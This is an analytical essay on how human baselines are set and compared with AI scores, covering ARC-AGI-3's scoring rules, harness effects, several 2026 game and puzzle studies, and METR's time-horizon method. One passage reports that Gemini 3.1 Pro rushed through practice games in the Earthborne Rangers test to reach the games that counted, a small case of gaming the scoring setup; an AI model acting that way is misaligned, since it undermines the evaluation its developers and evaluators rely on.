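The chance that at least two of ten randomly chosen people will complete a game is 26% if one person in ten can complete it, and 62% if one in five can. The data support the claim that some untrained people can solve each game on first sight, which is weaker than the technical report's conclusion that humans can "reliably" solve them.

A similar dispute arose over the previous benchmark, a set of coloured-grid puzzles described in *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). The foundation kept a puzzle only if at least two people had solved at least part of it within two tries, and its leaderboard then listed humans at 100%. It listed them at 98% on the original ARC, but that figure was one person's score on the private puzzles. Critics objected that the two figures measured different things, and that putting them side by side made the harder benchmark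 look slightly easier for people.

Chollet and colleagues tested 407 people, who solved 62% of the test grids they attempted, including many that were left out of the benchmark. For the puzzles that were kept, the success rate was 66% of attempts, or 75% when averaged by puzzle. These rates may still be too high to compare with official model scores, because the foundation moved the puzzles that most people found easy into a public training set. Critics estimated that people solved only about half of the semi-private puzzles they tried. A model that scores 60% on those puzzles could therefore be 40 points behind a human baseline of 100%, but somewhat ahead of the average person by the critics' estimate.

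### How action counts become a score

A model's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many actions it needs as well as on how many levels it completes. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the current rule. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model takes a actions, then

level score = (h/a)², up to a maximum of 115%

If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. An uncompleted level scores zero. The foundation squares the ratio of baseline actions to model actions to penalise brute force, meaning trying moves until something works. Without the square, the model that took 20 actions would score 50%.

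Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1, the second 2, and so on up to 5. In an invented example, a model matches people on two levels, takes twice as many actions on two others and never completes the last:

| Level | Human baseline | Model's actions | Level score | Weight | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 2 | 0.5 |
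| 3 | 30 | 30 | 100% | 3 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 25% | 4 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 50 | Not completed | 0% | 5 | 0.0 |

The game score is 5.5/15, or 37%, although the model completed four of the five levels. The rules also cap a game's score at the weighted share of levels completed, so even with perfect play on those four, the model could have scored at most 10/15, or 67%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

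To save money, the foundation stops a model that has used five times the human baseline on a level. The example of 100 actions against 10 can't occur in an official test, because the model would be stopped at 50 and score zero. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the effect of this limit negligible, since such a slow solution would earn at most 4%. The effect is that small on the level itself, but models must complete the levels in order, so a model stopped on the third level also can't score on the later ones, which have the most weight. People had a time limit but no limit on actions.

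### From the second-best player to the median

When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, and a level score could not exceed 100%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* noted that the headline comparison, 100% for humans against less than 1% for AI, used two different scales. The human figure was the share of games that at least two people could complete, while the AI figure was a squared measure of efficiency relative to one of the best players.

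In April the foundation changed both rules. The baseline became the median player's action count on each level, and the cap rose to 115%. ARC Prize said it changed the baseline because, on at least one level, an early choice made without enough information could put the lowest action count out of reach, so a baseline set by a very good run partly rewarded luck. It raised the cap because, under the old one, someone who easily beat the baseline on every level but one would still score below 100%. The changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

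The higher cap lets a very good level make up for a weaker one. As a result, 100% no longer quite means what the same post says it means, that the AI matched or beat the median on every level. In a game with five levels, a model with the maximum score on the first four could take 19% more actions than the median on the last and still get 100%. (The formula in the technical report is more generous still. It caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, which allows a level score of 132%, although the accompanying text gives the maximum as 115%.)

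### A median of the people who finished

The foundation calculates the new baseline only from people who completed the level, so, like other averages over successes, it may not represent the typical person who attempted it.

Suppose ten people try a level. Five complete it, in 20, 25, 30, 40 and 60 actions, and five never do. The baseline is 30, the median of the five successes. A model that completes the level in 50 actions scores only (30/50)², or 36%, even though it did better than six of the ten people: the five who failed and the one who took 60 actions. If failures counted as worse than any success, the median of all ten would not be a number of actions, because it would fall between the slowest success and a failure.

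The selection generally gets stronger in later levels. Only people who have completed the first seven levels can attempt the eighth, so its baseline comes from the players who were best at the game or most persistent. The baseline is also noisy when few people finish a level. When the number of finishers is even, the rule takes the slower of the middle two. Only two people finished the last level of sp80, so its baseline is the result of the slower one.

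Scoring people by the rule used for models gives a better guide to ordinary performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the public recordings that the average tester would have scored 48%. OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure, but anyone can check the estimate against the same recordings. It is plausible because people got no credit for levels they didn't complete, and the square and the cap lower the average even among those who finished. Someone who takes twice the median number of actions scores 25%, while someone who takes half is capped at 115%, so the two average 70%.

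The baseline therefore makes human performance look higher than it was, because it reflects the typical successful player rather than the typical player. This makes a model that scores below 100% look worse compared with humans, and it makes beating the baseline more impressive.

### From below 1% to nearly 100%

Scores stayed close to zero for the first few months. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings of the two models. The models often noticed what a key did but failed to work out the rule behind it, or mistook the game for a familiar one such as Tetris. They sometimes completed a level without understanding it. Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required the real rule, and the model never recovered from its mistake.

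Scores then rose very quickly. The table gives official results on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every model, while the provider adapter uses memory features that the model's developer built for it:

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
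| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The July figures come from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the latest scores with the standard harness, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists the higher scores for October and November.

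Even the standard column isn't perfectly consistent. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced a new prompt that explicitly invited models to carry notes from one move to the next. The foundation did not retest the six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000. Some of them might have done a little better with the new prompt, but the wording is unlikely to explain much of a rise from below 1% to 81%.

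Scores on the public games are weaker evidence because those games are easier and developers can study them. The foundation released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves. In August, NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. That result shows how much software around a model can add, but the foundation does not accept public-game results on its official leaderboard.

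### Two harnesses and two questions

GPT-6 Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% differ because of what the model could remember. OpenAI described the problem in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol did badly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model saw its past moves and short notes but not the reasoning behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, summarising older material instead of deleting it. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it generated about a sixth as much text.

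The claim that this beat Claude Opus 5's 30.2% compares scores from different sets of games, since Opus 5 got its score on the harder semi-private set. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on one set and 7.8% on the other. The experiment is much better evidence about the effect of the settings than about which model was stronger.

In September the foundation tested Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts. ARC Prize reported these results, among others (costs to the nearest $100):

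| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,100 | 98.6% for $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,700 | 99.9% for $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,200 | 98.0% for $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,800 | 96.7% for $23,500 |

Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning than without the adapter at maximum effort. The widely reported 62.7% and 99.9% are each the best of six results, and the small differences within the adapter column may be due to chance.

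Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many reports, including her own outlet's, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the models used different harnesses. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%. But her headline overstates the harness's role. Similar memory settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score only to 38.3%, and that was on easier games. Most of Astra's advantage over its predecessor therefore seems to come from the model, while the harness explains why Astra scored 99.9% rather than 62.7%.

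Both of Astra's scores are valid, but they measure different things. The standard harness compares models on the same simple interface, where each must decide what to write down. The adapter shows what a model can do with the memory its developer designed for it, which is closer to how customers use it. The choice can change the ranking, since Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra with the standard harness but loses to it with the adapter.

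The adapter seems fairer for a comparison with people, because the testers in San Francisco could remember their reasoning from one action to the next. François Chollet, the benchmark's creator, defended the simple harness at launch by arguing that a general intelligence shouldn't need special help with tasks that ordinary people manage without it. That is a good argument against software built specifically for these games, but ordinary memory is hardly special help. After OpenAI's experiment, he accepted general-purpose settings that are available to all customers and weren't developed for the benchmark. According to The Decoder, he thought comparisons could be uneven when companies use different settings, but found this acceptable if the settings and costs are clear.

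### Coloured pictures and grids of numbers

ARC Prize states that people and AI received identical information. That may be true, but people saw coloured shapes on a screen, while the harness OpenAI described returns each picture as text. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition: Perception, Not Planning, Governs ARC-AGI-3* (Banwait, 2026) argues that the main obstacle for models is perceiving the pictures from text, rather than planning.

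Banwait tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on the first level of one game in four ways. When given the screen as a grid of numbers, the model used 200 to 300 actions and still failed. When given a picture, it needed 12 to 24. Adding a written description of the layout brought this to 12, and letting the model write and run code brought it to 6. People needed about 10.

This is a large effect, but Banwait ran each version once, on one easy level, with a model from early 2026. A larger test in the same paper suggests that perception matters less. Banwait's agent, built on an open-weight model, scored 59.4% on the public games without a computed description of each screen and 63.5% with it. The agent could write code in both cases, so it may have been able to analyse the grid for itself.

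A second agent makes the subtitle harder to accept. Banwait's agent scored 16.53 on the hidden games of the foundation's competition, which allows one graphics processor and nine hours. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard with the same open-weight model and the same type of processor. Frieder's agents keep files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable programs. The files can't account for the whole result, because the system also used additional training, and Frieder attributes the result to many choices rather than one. Perception matters, but so do memory and the way an agent tests its ideas.

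Everyone in the foundation's study saw the coloured version, so the study can't show how much of the early gap between people and models comes from the format. Testing people on grids of numbers would help. If they also needed hundreds of actions, the format would explain much of the gap.

### What the action count leaves out

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize concludes that Astra matched and surpassed people by this measure. It also found that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people or better. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could complete the games.

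Actions are a reasonable measure of how much experience a player needs, and counting them avoids having to decide how many words of model reasoning equal a second of human thought. But the count leaves out thinking and running code, so a model can test a plan many times in a simulation it has written and then carry it out in a few moves. In a separate test with code tools, Astra wrote programs for the game with guards and patrols, including one that found routes through the maze and another that predicted the patrols. The human testers had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad. The foundation therefore treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, and the 96% does not come from that test.

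People also had little reason to save actions. They earned $5 for completing a game, however many moves they made, and had limited time, so it made sense to press keys just to see what happened. Astra had no 20-minute limit and nothing to gain from hurrying. OpenAI says that models are not told how they will be scored either, so neither side was deliberately minimising actions. People might well use fewer actions if the bonus depended on it, and a small study could measure the difference.

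People were cheaper than Astra, however. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize puts the human cost at $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses. People completed only 42% of the public games they tried, so each completed game cost about $35 including the bonus. Astra was therefore roughly ten times as expensive, although the games were not the same and model prices tend to fall.

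The foundation also estimates that the energy a tester's brain uses would cost 0.067 cents per game if bought as electricity. Comparing that with Astra's price would be unfair, because the price of using a model covers computers, staff and profit as well as power. The fee paid to a person is a better comparison, at least for someone deciding whether to hire a person or use a model.

### Why the foundation does not call it general intelligence

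According to Constantin, OpenAI used the 99.9% to declare the era of artificial general intelligence, or AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it does not think Astra's result shows this ability. It notes that it said at launch that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules, definite goals and a narrow format, and don't represent the complexity of the real world.

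In principle, the foundation can treat low scores as evidence that AGI has not arrived without accepting high scores as proof that it has, because passing the test could be necessary for AGI but not sufficient. A critic might still suspect it of moving the goalposts, since in April it called its human data "the receipt" for the claim that AGI had not arrived. Its earlier argument from low scores was weaker. Changing two memory settings roughly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score, so some of the failure that the foundation had attributed to models came from the test conditions.

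In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the psychologist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims about AI, similarly found the result impressive but not proof of AGI. He asked how robustly the model can build a working picture of an unfamiliar game, and expected it to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. The foundation's next benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, is supposed to test something closer to those tasks. Faisal reports that it is planned for early 2027 and will require new ideas rather than the application of known ones. A human baseline for it may be harder to define, because people who invent different things can't be ranked by how few moves they took.

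## New human studies run alongside model tests

The ARC Prize Foundation could afford to test hundreds of people on its own games. Most researchers who collect human data for a model test have less money and concentrate on matching one or two conditions, such as the time limit or the permitted actions. The usefulness of their comparisons then depends largely on the conditions they left unmatched.

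### Two minutes of play

Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *AI GAMESTORE*, tried to match playing time. They had a language model write simplified versions of 100 popular games from Apple's App Store and Steam, then played the games and corrected them. They recruited 106 people online, who each played ten randomly chosen games for 120 seconds per game. This gave about 1,060 plays, or ten to eleven per game on average. Players could restart a game within their two minutes but did not return to it in a later session.

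The models were too slow to play live, because a single reply takes several seconds. The harness therefore paused the game after every second of play, sent the model recent screenshots and its own notes, and waited for it to choose the key presses for the next second. After 120 such turns the model had also played for two minutes. With the pauses included, many models spent at least 20 minutes on a game. (The paper puts the models' total time at 12 to 18 times the human time in one place and at 15 to 20 times in another.)

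Pausing the game while a model thinks helped the models in some games and hurt them in others. A person who thinks for 30 seconds about how to sort coloured liquids into tubes uses up a quarter of the session, while a model loses no playing time. In a fast game, a person can react to an obstacle in a fraction of a second, but a model has to choose a full second of key presses in advance. Ying and colleagues looked separately at games that need little timing, to find out whether slow reactions explained the models' poor results. The scores were about the same, so the models must have had other problems. GPT-5.2 kept trying to pour liquid onto a different colour after the game had refused the move, and in a game based on Angry Birds it often shot away from the targets.

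Each game has its own points system, so the researchers set the median human score on each game to 100. On this scale, the seven models they tested in early 2026 scored between 4.7 and 8.3 overall. The overall score is a geometric mean, calculated by multiplying the 100 game scores and taking the hundredth root, which keeps a few enormous scores from dominating. A single zero would make the result zero, so the researchers counted every score below 1 as 1. Because of this method, the top score of 8.3 doesn't mean that the best model typically got 8% of the human score.

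The models scored below 1 on 30% to 40% of the games and usually between 10 and 30 on the rest. A model that scored 1 on 35 games and 20 on the other 65 would get 7.0 overall, although its ordinary average would be 13.4. If the researchers had set the minimum score at 0.1 and the model had scored 0.1 on those 35 games, its overall score would be 3.1. People were far ahead on any of these measures, but the size of their lead depends on the fairly arbitrary choice of minimum score.

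### Newer systems against the same players

*VISTA* reused the published human medians for the ten public AI GameStore games, and by October GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 120, 149 and 140 in three runs. The best of the original seven models had scored 9.0 on the same games.

Both the model and the harness had changed. VISTA stores every frame of the game and lets the model go back to earlier ones, enlarge parts of them and read off exact colours. The same model did substantially worse with a harness that followed the original design, so the gain did not come from the model alone. The human players had no similar tools. Someone who could pause the game every second, study enlarged screenshots and keep notes would probably also do better than someone playing live for two minutes.

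A score above 100 doesn't mean that the model beat the typical player on most of the games. Scores on a single game can go up to 10,000, so a model that got 60 on nine games and 10,000 on the tenth would score 100 overall. The medians are also imprecise, since each comes from only about ten people. The ten games were public before the model came out, so the researchers can't rule out that it had trained on them. A test on the other 90 games, which are private, would be much more convincing. Still, a rise from 9 to at least 120 in about eight months is too large to be noise, and the scores from early 2026 are out of date as a measure of the limits of AI.

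### Four answers for people and one for models

*Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (Wang, Insulla and Montanari, 2026) uses puzzles that people and models can both solve to see which of several correct answers each gives. The main study had 100 puzzles, 20 each of five kinds: making 24 from four numbers, finding a shortest path through a maze, placing rooks so that none attacks another, finding a square in Minesweeper that must be safe or must hold a mine, and placing a digit in a Sudoku. Every puzzle had three to eight correct solutions.

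People had 120 seconds per puzzle and could submit up to four answers. They were told when an answer was wrong, and could skip the puzzle after 90 seconds. The models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) attempted each puzzle in 100 separate runs, with one answer per run and no feedback or tools.

People solved 90.5% of the puzzles, while 98.0% to 99.9% of the models' answers were valid, depending on the model and settings. The rules on attempts favoured people, so they can't explain why the models did better. The selection of participants also favoured people, since only 112 of 162 recruits finished and the researchers kept 104 of them, dropping anyone with more than 30 responses marked as bad, a category that could include skips and timeouts. But the time limit worked against people, and the study can't show how many of the remaining 9.5% of puzzles they would have solved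 with another minute.

To measure how varied the correct answers were, Wang and colleagues used normalised entropy. If a puzzle has k solutions and a share p(j) of the correct answers use solution j, then

normalised entropy = −Σ p(j) log₂ p(j) / log₂ k

The score is 0 if everyone gives the same solution and 1 if all solutions are equally common. The averages were 0.82 for people, 0.48 for Claude, 0.45 for Gemini and 0.29 for GPT. For a puzzle with four solutions, 0.82 could mean that 58% of people give the most common solution and 14% give each of the others. A score of 0.29 could mean that the model gives one solution 91% of the time. The difference was largest on Sudoku, where people scored 0.91 and GPT scored 0.02.

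A success rate would not have shown this difference. It matters in practice if many copies of one model take over decisions that many people used to make, because the copies will tend to make the same choice even when others are just as good. It is also evidence about how models and people reach their choices. In a separate study with 417 participants, outlining some of the squares or mirroring the board changed the models' choices a lot and people's less. People's choices depended more on the puzzle they had just solved. Telling the models to answer like a human participant did not consistently make their choices more human.

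Each person solved each puzzle only once, so we don't know whether an individual person's choices vary more than a model's. If everyone looked for a legal Sudoku square by starting from a favourite corner, and each person would choose the same square every time, a hundred people would still give varied answers because their favourite corners differ. A hundred runs of one model are more like one person answering a hundred times without remembering the earlier answers. This objection applies less to the comparison between models, since the three models come from different companies and their choices were still generally closer to each other's than to people's.

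### Thirty games and one expert

Learning over repeated play is much harder to test with people. For *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, used Earthborne Rangers, a fairly obscure card-based game about exploring a wilderness. It had models play the game's introductory part 10 or 30 times in a row. The models had the rulebook, a card database and a map, and could take notes between games. Epoch AI told them to aim for the highest score in the last 20% of the games, so in a series of 30 they could use the first 24 to learn.

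GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro improved very little. They experimented little with their decks, although the strongest deck might allow twice the score of the weakest. They also kept losing cards to "fatigue", the game's form of damage. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round this way and random play loses 3.5, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1. The models completed between 2 and 3.5 more of the 21 objectives when the researchers gave them a written strategy guide, and a later, more specific guide helped more.

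The human reference, 20 of 21 objectives, comes from one experienced player's recollection of a recent game. That is enough to show that a person can complete nearly all the objectives, so the models' low scores are not due to an impossible task. We can't tell from it how many games that player took to get so good, or whether most people would ever reach that level. It is also not a fair reference for a model's first game. Epoch AI guesses that newcomers would complete between zero and eight objectives, and expects the models to start off better than many of them.

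The finding that the models didn't improve doesn't depend on the expert, because it compares the models' later games with their earlier ones. Showing that people learn faster would require a group of beginners to play the same number of games. At two to four hours per game, 30 games would take each beginner 60 to 120 hours, or 600 to 1,200 hours in total for a group of ten. Starting with one expert was therefore understandable, and the researchers were working on more rigorous human baselines when they published.

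The models tested also date from the first half of 2026. Scores on *ARC-AGI-3*, which also requires players to learn unfamiliar games, rose sharply in the following months, so these results are weak evidence of whether the latest models can learn Earthborne Rangers.

### Ten minutes against 100 steps

In the Wikipedia game, players start from one article and try to reach another by clicking only on links. *Can Language Models Play the Wikipedia Game?* (Hickey, Knight and Bishop, 2026) compared 26 language models, all now old, with nine people who played 109 games in total. People had ten minutes per game and reported their own results. Models had no time limit but could visit at most 100 articles. The best models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, succeeded about as often as people but needed more steps when they succeeded.

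The two limits are far from equivalent, since a person would have to choose a link every six seconds to visit 100 articles in ten minutes. People ran out of time in games that a model could have continued, which lowers the human success rate. The time limit also makes people look more efficient, because the average number of steps includes only successful games, and the limit cut off many of the long games that people might eventually have won.

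Hickey and colleagues partly corrected for this by treating human games that ran more than ten steps over the shortest route as unknown, a form of censoring. The pattern of extra steps still differed between models and humans. Each model game seemed to depend on one difficult link, which the model had the same chance of finding at every step. The human pattern fitted a series of smaller steps better. This difference is more interesting than the average and less sensitive to the time limit.

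"About as often" is also imprecise. GPT-4o won 71% of 100 games. If people's true rate was about the same, samples of this size could easily differ by 12 percentage points by chance. The actual uncertainty is greater, since nine people supplied all the human games and some were presumably much better than others. Players also reported their own results and may have been less careful about recording losses.

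The researchers could easily improve this study by stopping people and models after the same number of steps, say 30, and giving people as much time as they liked. If they also wanted a time limit, they could record how many steps each person had taken when time ran out and use the Kaplan-Meier method to estimate the cumulative solve curve.

### The same actions for people and models

*RoTA-Bench* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) matched nearly everything a researcher can control between its human and model tests. The player sees a solid object and has to rotate it until its outline matches a target. The player can choose from 24 rotations, in six directions and by 1, 5, 10 or 30 degrees. An attempt succeeds when the overlap between the two outlines, the area they share divided by the area they cover together, is at least 90%. It fails if the player gives up, makes 48 decisions, or makes 12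 rotations without improving on the best overlap so far.

These rules applied to both people and models. Both saw the same pictures and the same record of earlier moves, and people pressed buttons for the same actions that models wrote out as text. Twenty undergraduates, who got no practice, each did 20 of the 100 tasks, so four people tried each task. They succeeded in all 400 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 17% of the tasks, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 10%, and Claude Opus 5 in none.

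Because the actions are identical, Ma and colleagues could also compare individual moves. They found 211 cases in which a person and GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same view of the same object. The model improved the match between the outlines but turned the object further from the correct position in 19.4% of these cases, compared with 10.9% for people. Solving a task sometimes requires accepting a worse match for a while, so a simple program that always picks the rotation with the best immediate overlap solves only 39% of the tasks.

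Because the rules were shared, the interface is unlikely to explain a gap of 83 percentage points. The result still isn't a general measure of spatial ability, since identical conditions can suit one side better. *VISTA*'s zooming and stored frames helped a great deal in other games, and a similar harness might help here, but two agent systems built on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in only 16% and 2% of the tasks. The ranking of the models is less certain than the human lead. With 100 tasks per model, the difference between 17% and 10% could be due to chance, so the study is not evidence that GPT-6 Astra is worse at this than its predecessor.

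### What new studies still cannot match

A researcher who runs a new study can give people and models the same problems, actions, number of attempts and feedback, but can't equalise their prior experience. RoTA-Bench uses abstract objects made from icons so that nobody would recognise them, but people still bring a lifetime of experience with handling objects. AI GameStore uses imitations of bestselling games that some participants had probably played. When 25 people compared ten of the adaptations with videos of the originals, they rated the mechanics 86 out of 100 for similarity. The paper rightly presents this as evidence that the adaptations are faithful, but the similarity also means that practice on the originals would carry over. Models will also have been trained on text about many of the same games.

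Researchers can measure how much experience matters by testing both new and practised players. GameWorld, another set of browser games used to test *VISTA*, has results from two graduate students who had the same limit of 100 actions per task. One had never seen the games, and the other had studied the rules and practised the controls. The design would work well with 20 people in each group instead of one.

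Thinking time is the constraint that these studies handle least consistently:

| | Does thinking use up a person's limit? | Does thinking use up a model's limit? |
|---|---|---|
| AI GameStore | Yes, the game keeps running | No, the game pauses |
| Multiple-solution puzzles | Yes, after 120 seconds | Only through a cap on the length of the output |
| Wikipedia game | Yes, after ten minutes | No, only steps count |
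| RoTA-Bench | No, only decisions count | No, only decisions count |

The multiple-solution study suggests why no fixed rate can convert human thinking time into model text. Arithmetic puzzles took people longer than any other kind, but models wrote the least reasoning for them. Models wrote the most reasoning for mazes, which took people less time than average. A rate that was fair for arithmetic would be badly wrong for mazes. RoTA-Bench avoids the problem by letting both people and models think freely, and its participants finished 99% of their attempts in under five minutes. This approach works for comparing what people and models can do, but an employer or a patient may care how long they take. In that case, the right measure to report is total time, including a model's pauses.

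Whether a model matches people can depend on its reasoning effort, which researchers can adjust for many models but not for people. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models at low and high reasoning effort on a guessing game. One of four buttons lights up red 90% of the time and the others 50%, and the player tries buttons for 2 to 15 rounds before naming the 90% button. Perfect play succeeds in 67.8% of games. People succeeded in about 61%, roughly the same as the best models. Higher effort made the models much better at drawing a conclusion from what they had seen, but only slightly better at deciding which button to try.

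The people in that study played in a live one-hour competition, and 46 of the 50 finished all 100 games. Those 46 had at most 36 seconds per game on average, or less than four seconds per choice. Nobody knows how they would have done with two hours. Guiomar and colleagues could have given half of the participants that long, which would be a reasonable counterpart to the models' two levels of effort. The interface also stopped people from pressing unavailable buttons, while models could waste a round by choosing one. Excluding the games in which that happened didn't change the main pattern.

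Incentives are hardest to compare, because people respond to money and boredom while models respond to instructions. Participants in the multiple-solution study earned $12 plus 10 cents per correct answer. Once they could skip a puzzle, they could earn at most 10 cents by staying for the remaining 30 seconds, so a tired participant had little reason to continue. A model's instructions can also have side effects. In the Earthborne Rangers test, only the last games counted, and Gemini 3.1 Pro ended games 21 to 24 as quickly as it could to reach them, losing its last chances to practise. Paying people only for their final games might tempt some of them to do the same, and it would be worth testing this before comparing human and model learning curves.

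## Human completion time as a yardstick

Most of the studies so far set a limit and count how many people and models succeed within it. METR instead measures how long people take to complete each task, uses that time as the task's difficulty, and works out how difficult a task each model can do. The result is a length of time, such as two hours, which is easier to grasp than a percentage on an unfamiliar benchmark. It is also easy to misunderstand, because it refers to how long a person takes to do the task, not how long the model takes.

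### From people's times to a model's horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method:

1. Collect tasks of very different lengths. The original 170 included 97 from HCAST, METR's set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours. Another 7 were research problems from RE-Bench, and 66 were single steps that take seconds, such as choosing which of four files is most likely to contain a password.
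2. Have skilled people do the tasks, and time them. METR calls these people baseliners.
3. Give each task a length, which is the geometric mean of the successful times.
4. Have each model attempt each task about eight times, and score every run as a success or a failure.
5. Fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve along which the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.

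A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people take to complete it. If three people take one, two and four hours, the length is two hours, while the ordinary average is 2 hours 20 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the geometric mean predicted models' results better than the ordinary average. AI GameStore also used the geometric mean for its overall scores. One of the main authors of the Kwa paper, writing for METR nine months later, estimated that ordinary averages would be about 25% higher than geometric means.

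If t is the task's length, h the model's time horizon and β the steepness of its curve, the chance of success is

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

With natural logarithms, this simplifies to p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β). Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and a β of 1. Its predicted success rate is 50% on two-hour tasks, 20% on eight-hour tasks and 80% on 30-minute tasks, so its "80% horizon" is 30 minutes. The models in the 2025 paper had 80% horizons four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

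A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may still succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

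The horizons grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months. This trend made the method famous, but equal proportional increases in human time don't necessarily mean equal increases in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used the results of 26 models to estimate how hard each task is for AI. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30, but it rose fairly steadily outside that range. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller advance than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

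A change that makes a task take humans longer can even raise a model's success rate. One HCAST task involves searching a set of documents for a fact. When Kwa and colleagues gave the files meaningless names and said less about where to look, the human time rose from 24 to 53 minutes, and o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original instructions mentioned an "AR report", and o1 often searched for those exact words, found nothing and guessed.

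### What happened to the failed runs

The human times for the longer tasks come from 286 successful runs. The paper reports approximately 460 attempts in its appendix and 558 in its main text, so between 51% and 62% succeeded. METR excluded the failures when it calculated task lengths. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 HCAST tasks that had no usable human times.

Kwa and colleagues give two reasons for leaving failures out. First, they would have needed many more runs to estimate how the chance of success on each task grows with time. Second, people often failed for reasons that don't apply to models. Some lacked the expertise for the task, and others got bored or interrupted. The pay also encouraged people to guess quickly or give up so they could move on to a task where they expected to earn more.

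The second reason is only partly convincing. It makes sense to exclude people who lacked the expertise, because the task's length is supposed to be the time a qualified person needs. But if a qualified person leaves after three hours, the task would have taken that person more than three hours, and excluding that attempt makes the task look shorter. Models also give up. The researchers read 32 of o1's failed runs and found that it had abandoned the task prematurely in half of them.

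Suppose four qualified people attempt a task. One finishes in an hour, another finishes in four hours, a third gives up after three, and the last runs out of time after eight. METR's method uses only the two successes and gives the task a length of two hours. If the failures count as "longer than three hours" and "longer than eight hours", the Kaplan-Meier estimate of the median is four hours. A model that solves the task would then get credit for a four-hour task instead of a two-hour one.

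Leaving out failures therefore makes models look worse, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. They think the bias is greatest for long tasks, on which people often succeeded less than half the time. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

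METR also calculated a horizon for its baseliners in the same way as for models, with failures included. It was only about 1.5 hours, although METR paid people for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider this artificially low because baseliners had an incentive to leave early. They are probably right, but a model's two-hour horizon does not mean that it equals a person for up to two hours, since METR's skilled professionals fell short of two hours by the same measure.

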